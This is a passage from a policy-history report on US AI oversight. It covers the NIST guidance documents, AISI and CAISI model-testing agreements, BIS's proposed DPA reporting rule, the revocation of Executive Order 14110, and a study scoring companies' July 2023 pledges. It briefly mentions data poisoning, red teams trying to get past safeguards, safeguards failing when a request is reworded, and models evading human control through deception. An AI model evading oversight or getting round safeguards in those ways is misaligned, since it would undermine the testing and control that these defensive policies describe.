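The profile is voluntary, and NIST intended it for a wider audience than AI developers, so a hospital that buys a chatbot can use it too. The July commitments applied only to the companies that signed them.

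### SP 800-218A, on secure development

The second companion, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, extended NIST's existing advice on writing secure software to the development of AI models. NIST first published it as a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June.

The document is a supplement that adds AI-specific tasks and recommendations to the original framework's practices, so readers need both. NIST intends it for companies that produce models, companies that build systems with those models, and organisations that buy the systems.

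For example, Booth and colleagues recommend checking data before training for signs of tampering or "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave later. They also recommend protecting model weights from unauthorised access and changes.

The advice on weights matches the third July pledge. The advice on training data goes beyond that pledge and is closer to the order's required report on how companies protected the training process. A company that followed SP 800-218A would have had much to include in that report, but the order did not direct companies to follow the publication or measure their security against it.

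NIST quoted the instruction in the order as the reason for writing the document. Like AI 600-1, SP 800-218A is final but voluntary.

### AI 800-1, on deliberate misuse

AI 800-1 came from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new part of NIST. NIST, rather than the order itself, created the institute, together with a consortium of outside organisations, to continue the work the order had begun.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2024 and a longer second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Both drafts set out seven objectives, practices for achieving each one, and records a company could keep to show what it had done.

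Suppose a developer is planning a model that will know more biology than any existing one. Under the second draft, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Study similar models already in use and forecast what the new one will be able to do.
2. Describe a possible attack, such as a lone person with little scientific training trying to obtain and release a known virus. List the steps involved and those the model could make easier.
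3. Estimate how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do, compared with what the same person could achieve using existing tools.
4. Plan safeguards, and decide whether the model needs protection against theft.
5. Test the model's abilities, starting with cheap tests. If it does badly on easy biology questions, it probably lacks the more dangerous skills. If the result is worrying or unclear, move to a more realistic test, such as asking beginners to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help.
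6. Have a red team try to get past the safeguards.
7. Decide whether and how to release the model, then watch for misuse.

The sixth step is difficult because real attackers may have more time than the red team. AISI recommended comparing the team's skills, resources and time with those of a likely attacker. If the team was at a disadvantage, the developer could compensate by giving it more access to the model or an easier task. If the team still failed, that would be better evidence that the safeguards worked.

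AISI warned that safeguards often fail when someone rewords a harmful request, and that success in a test may not carry over to the real world. It also wrote that the relationship between the computing power used to train a model and the model's abilities and risks is uncertain. AI 800-1 therefore uses the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but not its computing thresholds.

### How AI 800-1 compares with the pledges

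AI 800-1 covers the subjects of five July pledges and usually asks for more.

| July commitment | Advice in the second draft | What goes beyond the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team major new models | Test abilities during and after training, and red-team the safeguards | Match the testers' resources to those of a real attacker |
| Protect unreleased weights | Protect the weights and anything else that would help someone recreate the model | If a model depends on secrecy, develop it only when the risk of theft is low enough |
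| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Set up bounties | Promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith |
| Publish reports on new models | Publish regular reports | Describe safeguards, relevant training data and how the company makes release decisions |
| Share information about risks | Share risk-management practices and verified reports of misuse | Use a standard format and send reports to incident databases |

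The order does not mention bounties, so AISI's advice on them may have come from the pledge. But AISI could have got the idea without the pledge, because software companies had been paying people to report bugs for years and AISI referred AI developers to those programmes.

The drafts leave out much of the rest of the July text. AISI excluded bias and discrimination from the first draft, and neither draft covers accidents. Both drafts concern people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, so a model that copies itself unprompted has no obvious place in them. AISI mentioned deception, one of the dangerous abilities in the order's definition, in the first draft's introduction but removed the reference from the second draft. If NIST had finished AI 800-1 and companies had based their reports on it, the companies might have told the government less about self-replication than under the temporary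 list.

### Where the drafts credit the pledges

AI 800-1 contains the clearest written link between the commitments and NIST's guidance. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that companies publish regular reports on their models and cited the September 2023 version of the commitments in an endnote. In the second, it moved the reference into the main text and suggested that companies consider aligning their reports with public commitments, including the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct and pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul.

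This link is limited to public reports, which the order did not require from developers, and both references appear in the advice on transparency. The practices on testing, security and bounties address the same topics as the commitments but do not cite them.

Company practice had a broader influence. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cited safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, in its advice on listing possible attacks. For monitoring misuse, it cited policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven original signatories therefore appear in the endnotes. For publishing test results, the institute cited the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-4 and Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

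The pledges may have encouraged companies to write some of these documents, especially the public reports on new models. If so, the pledges shaped AI 800-1 indirectly, by giving AISI examples to use. But the immediate reason companies wrote the policies on misuse was the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023.

### Comments on the drafts

AISI took comments on the first draft until 9 September 2024 and heard from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes that followed: appendices on measuring risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse; advice for other organisations, such as cloud providers and app stores; and revisions to make the guidelines more useful to developers who release their models' weights.

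NIST also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do. If a search engine gives the same instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is small. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming models for existing dangers. However, the comparison includes existing models, so a series of new models could each add a little risk and pass, even if the last was much more dangerous than the first.

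Industry groups wanted more flexible advice that was easier to apply. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked AISI to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed, and to allow for differences between models. AISI instead removed "aspirational" from its definition of the objectives, but added a note that some might not be achievable with current science. It also added "if necessary" to the objective on protecting models from unauthorised access, which makes sense for developers that publish their weights, because published weights don't need protection from theft.

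The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The changes on open models are consistent with that claim. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, asked in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to networks of AI systems working together. The first draft already included reports to incident databases. AISI added other developers as possible recipients but did not add a practice on networks of AI systems.

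Researchers concerned with AI safety had mixed success in shaping the second draft. IAPS, a think tank, proposed reorganising the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from the first risk assessment to the review of incidents. AISI kept its seven objectives but added a diagram matching them to the stages of that cycle. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the extra detail on timing and said several changes matched the center's suggestions. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for future guidance on accidents and on models whose goals differ from their developers' intentions, neither of which the second draft covered.

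The privacy group EPIC (2024) objected to the voluntary approach and urged NIST to work with other agencies on enforceable standards. AISI moved slightly the other way, describing the text as "guidelines" at the start of the first draft and as "voluntary guidelines" at the start of the second.

### Weaker wording in the second draft

NIST's list of changes leaves out some that reduced what AISI expected of developers. They become clear from a comparison of the two texts.

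| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Set a limit for each type of attack | Match safeguards to expected abilities and consider the company's tolerance for risk |
| Outside testers | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence as one of several factors |
| Release | Go ahead only if the risk is adequately managed. Otherwise change, delay or cancel the release | If the risk is not adequately managed, decide whether to change or delay the release |
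| A model that safeguards cannot make safe enough | Consider major changes or not developing it at all | Consider major changes, including a delay in development |
| Who receives details of risk management | Independent people who are able to expose failings publicly | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |

The change on outside testers matters most for a comparison with the pledges. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) called for "external experts that are meaningfully independent from the model developer", close to what companies had promised in July 2023. The second draft, AISI's final published advice, was weaker than the pledge on this point. In it, AISI told developers to choose a red team for its ability to succeed, considering its independence along with its expertise and range of perspectives.

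AISI kept other strict advice, including its recommendation that developers change or halt development if they learned of an increased risk that someone would gain access to a model that had to stay secret. The new appendices made the advice on testing much more specific. AISI did not explain why it weakened the passages in the table, and the public summaries of the comments do not show who asked for each change.

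### Voluntary testing agreements

While AISI was writing testing advice for companies, it also began testing models itself. In August 2024, it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the July 2023 commitments. It then evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. NIST published the evaluations in November and December 2024, and the second draft of AI 800-1 cites both.

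The companies entered these agreements voluntarily. Section 4.2 of the order let the government demand information about models but not access to them. The agreements are better seen as a way for companies to keep their first pledge, which called for testing by outside experts, than as an application of the order's reporting requirement.

The testing agreements also outlasted the order. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*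 identified the earlier agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Four of the five companies now in the testing programme had signed the July commitments, DeepMind through Google. The fifth, xAI, never signed them. The other three original signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, are not among the companies named.

According to NIST, the agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what a model can do without its usual refusals. Staff from other agencies may take part through a task force on national security risks, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

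The voluntary agreements let government experts examine a model themselves, sometimes using classified knowledge that the company does not have. Under the mandatory reports, they would have relied on the company's account of its own tests. The advantage of the reporting duty was that it applied to every developer above the threshold, whereas a company can decline to sign a voluntary agreement.

The testing now has a narrower purpose. The first July pledge covered bias and discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks, whereas NIST describes CAISI's work mainly in terms of national security and international competition. NIST does not say in its announcement that CAISI will publish every result.

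### AI 800-1 after the order

The revocation did not immediately end work on AI 800-1. The first draft had relied on the order and an earlier law, the National AI Initiative Act. The second draft also cited Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which told the U.S. AI Safety Institute to write guidance on testing these models and managing their risks. The institute therefore had grounds for the project that did not depend on the order.

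NIST updated its page on the second draft on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, and kept the comment period open until 15 March. CDT (2025), a civil liberties group, was among those that commented that month. The project then slowed or stopped. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still describing AI 800-1 as a draft and as an active project as of August 2025. There is no sign that NIST has completed it since.

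## The attempt to put the reporting duties into a regulation, 2024

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department until 28 January 2024 to start requiring reports from AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) met the deadline with a compulsory survey, a tool it had used for decades. In September it proposed a regulation that would have added quarterly reports. If BIS had completed the regulation, it would have given section 4.2 of the order its firmest legal form. The proposal contained even less of the July 2023 commitments' language than the order did.

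### The January survey

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey on 26 January 2024 at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety results, according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024). Her description was too broad, because the order's interim thresholds excluded nearly every model then in use. She did not say what the government might do with the answers.

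BIS sent out the survey the same day. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the survey among the tasks that agencies had finished on time and stated that companies also had to report large computing clusters.

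The department did not name the companies. Bloomberg Law had expected OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to be among those reporting. In *AI disclosures*, Holmes (2024) asked NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had filed one. All six named companies were original July signatories (counting Google for its parent, Alphabet), but the list was a journalist's guess at who had reported. NIST replied, but there is no sign that it released any reports.

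The secrecy was normal for a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) survey. In a letter to companies about an earlier survey, BIS promised to publish answers only in aggregate and treated even a company's participation as exempt from freedom of information requests.

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says in general terms that, by the order's first anniversary, companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* also refers to initial responses from major developers and computing providers.

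It is unclear which models those red-team results concerned. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Companies may have reported on smaller models or on ones still in development, or a few may have had larger models that the public did not know about. The survey still gave the government some test results, which the July commitments had not guaranteed.

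### How quarterly reporting would have worked

A survey collects information once, but Biden had told the department to collect it "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024, BIS published its proposed rule on advanced AI models and large computing clusters in the Federal Register. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the regulations governing the bureau's industrial surveys.

The rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres counted as companies. An American developer could not have avoided reporting by training a model abroad. A foreign company with no American subsidiary could have trained one on rented American computers without reporting under this rule. The separate proposal for cloud providers addressed that gap.

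Suppose an American developer plans to begin a training run above the threshold in September. It would have gone through these steps:

1. By 15 April, the developer emails BIS to say that it plans such a run. Each notification covers the next six months, in this case until 15 October.
2. BIS sends the developer detailed questions.
3. The developer answers within 30 days.
4. If the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 days to correct them. If BIS wants something clarified, the developer has seven days to reply but can ask for longer.
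5. The developer notifies BIS again on each quarterly date (15 July, 15 October, 15 January and 15 April) for as long as it has such activities or plans.
6. Once it has none, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters and can then stop.

Companies that had fully answered the January survey would have had to report only what had changed since. Under the rule, developers could have started training without waiting for permission or for BIS's questions. Officials could also have learned about a model only after its training had begun. If a developer decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June, its next notification would not have been due until 15 July.

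BIS's questions had to cover four subjects but could go beyond them. Three came almost word for word from the order: training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth was "other information" about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. In its introduction to the rule, BIS listed this fourth subject among the order's requirements, but the order contains only the first three. The addition would have given officials much more freedom to ask about new dangers, but it would have made it harder for companies to predict what they might have to disclose.

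### Changes to the thresholds

BIS kept the main numbers but revised some of the conditions attached to them.

| | Interim threshold in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 training operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Above the same figure, "without sparsity" |
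| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

"Sparsity" is a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Chip makers often advertise the resulting speed, which can be twice the ordinary one, so BIS's wording prevented that figure from inflating a cluster's size. The higher network speed would have excluded some clusters with slower connections. Dropping the single data centre condition would have brought in others, since a developer could no longer stay below the threshold by spreading linked machines across several buildings.

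The proposal also partly settled how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two, which matches the standard formula for estimating training compute. BIS still did not say what numerical precision to use when measuring a cluster's speed.

Under BIS's definition, training included later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the proposal applied to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, and it defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations in its initial training and another 1.1 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total would be just over the threshold. Its developer could have argued that these were two runs, neither of them large enough to report.

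The regulation's trigger was simpler than the order's in one respect. A developer had to notify BIS of any AI training run above the threshold, whether or not the model met the five-part definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition mattered only for the questions that followed the notification. This removed much of the difficulty of deciding before training whether a model would be dangerous.

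### Respondents, secrecy and penalties

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It expected the reports to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each. This is far more than the 8 to 14 hours BIS estimates for an ordinary survey response, but still a small burden for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold.

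BIS would have kept the answers confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. It described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A single collection describing the security of every leading AI company would be very attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

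The proposal contained no new penalties. The subpoenas, fines and prison terms in the existing survey regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have applied to a developer that ignored the bureau's questions. They were less suited to a developer that never sent a first notification, since BIS would not have sent it any questions. Section 705 fills most of that gap by making it an offence to wilfully disobey any regulation issued under that section.

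The same regulations let BIS exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, though BIS did not have to do so. The exemption makes sense for a new factory with little to report, but a new AI company with enough money could have trained a very large model in its first year.

### How little of the July wording was left

The proposed rule fails the wording test almost completely. The table compares its testing and security provisions with the pledges.

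| July commitments | Text of the proposed regulation |
|---|---|
| Red-team major public releases, using inside and outside testers | Report any developed dual-use foundation model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing" |
| Give significant attention to five groups of risks | No list of risks to test for |
| Limit staff access to unreleased weights, detect insider threats and store the weights securely | Report the "physical and cybersecurity measures" that protect the weights |
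| Publish the results of safety evaluations | Send results to BIS, which keeps them confidential |

BIS repeated the order's temporary list of four test subjects, including tool use and self-replication, only in its explanation of why it needed the information. The list had probably come from the July text. BIS would presumably have asked companies about these subjects, but the regulation itself did not mention them. Its definition of red-teaming did include the order's phrase "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which left some room for questions about bias.

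By contrast, BIS copied the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model into the regulation, including the passage on evading human control through "deception or obfuscation". That passage closely follows the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The text that companies would have had to obey therefore included language from a research paper but not the pledges' most distinctive language.

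In the proposed regulation, BIS also dropped the order's link to NIST's guidance and referred only to "relevant" red-team testing. BIS could still have based its questions on the AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, AI 800-1, but was not required to. As under the order, a company that had run no tests would have had no results to report.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Biden's order cited the DPA without naming a provision, as Covington pointed out. In the proposed rule, BIS named section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code. The section lets the president obtain information and require reports from "any person" when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence confirming that this authority covers obtaining information for studies of American industry's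 ability to support national defence.

Before the government can use the section's power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that section 4.2 went beyond this power. He was then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation of new technology. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that the act exists to increase defence production in emergencies, that only Congress can make new law, and that AI presented no emergency.

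The emergency argument is the weakest of the three. Section 705 applies whenever the act is in force and does not mention an emergency. In its letter about an earlier survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed rocket propulsion, semiconductors and healthcare among the industries it had already worked with. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a later critic, Mehra (2025), quotes the act's aim of meeting defence needs during "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", which is hard to reconcile with a power limited to emergencies.

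Chilson's constitutional argument depends on his reading of the statute. If section 705 covers these reports, Congress authorised them when it passed the act, and the AI bills it was considering in 2024 did not take that authority away. If it does not, the president had no other obvious power to demand them.

Chilson's remaining argument, about the act's purpose, is much better. BIS usually surveys an industry to find out whether it can supply what the country needs, sometimes so that the government can pay to expand production. Chilson pointed out that section 4.2 would not produce any more AI and might discourage companies from building larger models. He also thought that demands for information on an "ongoing" basis amounted to permanent supervision of an industry.

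Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised a similar objection with Raimondo at a hearing in June 2024, saying that the companies concerned had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that "it's not tanks and missiles" but that modern defence depended on AI, semiconductors, data centres and drones, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, a free-market advocacy group, objected that the country had no shortage of AI for the government to remedy. Raimondo's answer showed that AI matters to defence, but not why officials needed these particular reports.

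### The government's reasoning

BIS gave a fuller answer in September. It wrote that makers of military equipment already used AI to improve the handling of aircraft, citing flights in which software had piloted a jet-powered drone. Makers of surveillance equipment used it to pick signals out of noise, and security companies used it to respond to cyberattacks. Dual-use foundation models might improve all these products, so the government needed to know who was building the models and whether American defence companies could get them.

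From there, BIS justified each set of questions:

- **Training plans and clusters:** The answers would help officials decide whether to encourage more development or support particular kinds of model.
- **Tests of safety and reliability:** An unreliable model could cause a fatal accident if a manufacturer built it into a weapon.
- **Security:** The armed forces could not depend on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate.
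- **Dangerous abilities:** Officials needed to prepare the defence industry for the possibility that foreign enemies or non-state groups would misuse the models.

The first justification fits section 705 easily, because industrial surveys count producers and measure capacity. The next two are also reasonable, since industry's ability to support national defence depends on the quality of its products as well as the quantity. The last is harder to defend. A company's test of whether its chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon gives officials information about a danger to the public, but not much about the capacity of American industry. BIS tried to connect the two by saying that the results might show a need for investment in safer systems or in safeguards against theft.

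The Bureau of Industry and Security did not help this argument when it said in its press release that the information was vital to making sure that AI would "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The rule contained no such standards, and the phrase sounds more like product regulation than a study of industrial capacity.

BIS had to tie every question to national defence, which may also help explain why so little of the July text remained. The same constraint probably helps explain why the order's temporary list left out societal risks.

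### Whether the reports went too far

Mehra, then a law student at Yale, made the critics' case more carefully in a piece for the Mercatus Center, a generally pro-market research centre at George Mason University. She accepted that the broad wording of section 705 "would grant the president significant discretion" over reporting by AI developers. But officials can use that discretion only to enforce or administer the act, and she argued that the order's concerns about ethics, bias and job losses had too little to do with national defence.

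Her criticism applies better to the order as a whole than to section 4.2. The passages she quotes on labelling AI content, discrimination and lost jobs come from the order's opening statements of policy, and Biden did not use the DPA to require reports on any of those subjects. Section 4.2 refers to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Chilson quoted this wording and dismissed it as too general. It is general, but the DPA is meant to protect the continuous supply of things the country needs.

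Mehra also argued from the act's history. In 1950 its definition of national defence covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure. She took this as evidence that the act deals with concrete crises and physical supplies, and thought that Trump had stretched it to keep meat plants open during the pandemic, and Biden to speed up production of baby formula. But each of these amendments widened the act, and its current definition of critical infrastructure covers systems that are "physical or cyber-based", which can include software.

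She thought courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they are reluctant to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political importance unless it said so clearly. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 power plant case. AI is important enough, but the doctrine concerns the power the government is claiming. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork, which would cost $1 million even at $200 an hour. An order to delay or redesign models would have been much more vulnerable to such a challenge.

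Some researchers already supported applying the DPA to AI. Before the order, CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, had concluded that the act's application to AI "can be substantial". The best legal reply to the critics, though, is that asking a company for information is different from telling it what to make. Rozenshtein drew this distinction in Lawfare in February 2026, when the Defense Department was threatening to use the DPA against Anthropic. He thought Biden's use of the act would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA did not reach AI at all, but would not make every demand lawful. Biden had not used the act's "core compulsion powers", which Rozenshtein described in The Volokh Conspiracy's version of the article (2026) as "designed for steel mills and tank factories".

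The wording of section 705 gave the government a good case for the January survey and a somewhat weaker one for the regulation. The survey resembled many that BIS had done before. The regulation would have required reports for as long as a company kept training large models, and its fourth subject was open-ended, although the statute directs officials to define the scope of an inquiry first. However, section 705 expressly allows the president to "require such reports", and the 2003 sentence mentions industry studies as one example of the power without limiting it to them. BIS could have reduced the legal risk by dropping the fourth subject or setting a date to review the programme.

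Mehra's proposals suggest that the disagreement was partly about how a president explained the demand. She thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security weaknesses in order to guard against foreign enemies. She also suggested requiring developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses of AI. That would have gone further than BIS's rule, which required no evaluation or training.

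### Comments, and the end of the proposal

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, data storage and the thresholds. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on BIS to withdraw the rule. The foundation repeated that AI was not an emergency, and argued that indefinite reporting would discourage innovation and put trade secrets at risk. The concern about secrets was fair, though section 705 makes it a crime for officials to leak them. The claim about innovation is less convincing because the rule applied to so few companies and did not restrict what they could build.

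The foundation had also sued for documents. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) describes how the foundation asked the Commerce Department in November 2023 for records about the decision to use the DPA, and went to court when none had arrived after nearly two months. In its complaint in *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), the foundation sought messages from senior officials that mentioned both AI and the DPA, but did not ask the court to decide whether section 4.2 was lawful.

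In November 2024, a month after comments closed, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. There is no sign that BIS ever issued a final rule, and the survey regulations on its website end at section 702.6, just before where the new section would have gone.

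The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect the reports, but not the legal authority to collect them. BIS had also relied on section 705 and on a 2012 order by Barack Obama that delegated the section's power to the Commerce Department. A later administration could therefore survey AI developers again without a new law, as long as Congress kept the DPA in force. It would face the same legal objections, because no court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 covers such reports.

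## Revocation and what replaced the order, 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with one line in a list of 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The list did not include the July 2023 commitments, which a president could not revoke because they were the companies' own promises.

In 2026 the Trump administration asked AI developers for voluntary cooperation in two documents, an executive order on cybersecurity and a two-page accord that six companies signed. Neither borrowed much from the 2023 documents. California, New York and Illinois passed laws that bind developers, and California's law borrows from both the 2023 commitments and Executive Order 14110.

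### One line in a list

Executive Order 14148 (2025) revoked Biden's AI order but gives no reason for dropping that order in particular. Its opening section attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and the order mentions AI only where it lists the title of Biden's order. Three days later, Trump gave a reason in Executive Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

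In June 2026, President Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That phrase exaggerates the burden of the order's reporting duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had expected at most 15 companies to file reports, and section 4.2 did not limit what they could build.

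The revocation mainly cancelled instructions to agencies. The Commerce Department no longer had to collect reports from developers, and the White House budget office no longer had to write guidance on labelling official content. Trump told the heads of two White House councils to review everything agencies had already done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate", so NIST's published guidance stayed in place unless someone withdrew it.

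Trump also left two related documents in place that day, his own 2021 order on foreign customers of American cloud companies and Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. However, he ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days.

In March 2025 Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). He cited the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The letter was probably necessary because Biden had used the second act for the provisions on cloud customers.

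### Whether the pledges still apply

The companies had promised to keep their July commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. BIS never finished its rule, so no such federal regulation took effect, and the commitments, read literally, outlasted the order.

Biden's officials had never treated the order as a replacement for the pledges. When Apple signed the pledges in July 2024, nine months after the order, the White House (2024) called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Signing up a new company would have made little sense if the expiry clause had already taken effect.

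TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had removed a reference to the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them, which was the most direct statement from a signatory after the revocation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published that August, also says the pledges "were not undone". No Trump administration official appears to have said whether the commitments still apply.

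### Scoring the signatories

That study, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, is the most detailed check on whether companies kept their promises. The researchers divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored all 16 signatories on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

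A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple had the lowest score at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Scores also varied widely between pledges.

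| Pledge | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling audio and visual content | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and scored automatically. The other half averaged 84% |
| Sharing information | About 53% | Every company had joined a forum, but only two showed that they shared information with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
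| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

On weight security, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Amazon and Google were the only others to score anything. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, which the pledge had specifically called for. (The results section of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the scores of the individual companies work out at 17%.)

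A company could score zero here and still protect its models. Apart from the sixth pledge, on public reports, the companies had not promised to publish anything about how they met their commitments, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some of the eleven also had little to protect. Meta published the weights of its main models, and several of the business software companies largely didn't develop models. But Wang and colleagues were right that companies could disclose more without much risk, because at least one company had met each indicator.

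The weak results on weights illustrate what the order's reporting duty could have added. Section 4.2 required developers above the threshold to tell the government how they protected their weights, which would have given officials information that was almost entirely unavailable to the public. The study would not have picked up such reports, including any filed in response to the January 2024 survey, because BIS kept them confidential.

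Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. They were also the only two companies that could show red-teaming on every subject in the first pledge. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

There are two reasons to be careful with the totals. The researchers scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024, whether or not it was powerful enough to fall within the pledges' scope, so a company with a weaker model could lose points for not doing something it had not strictly promised. The vaguer pledges were also hard to score. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

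Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the pledges had changed companies' behaviour. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which had commercial and reputational reasons to publish safety work even without the pledges. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. The researchers recommended that future commitments be more specific, fit each company's business and allow the public to check them, for example through a progress report after six months.

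### The signing that Trump cancelled

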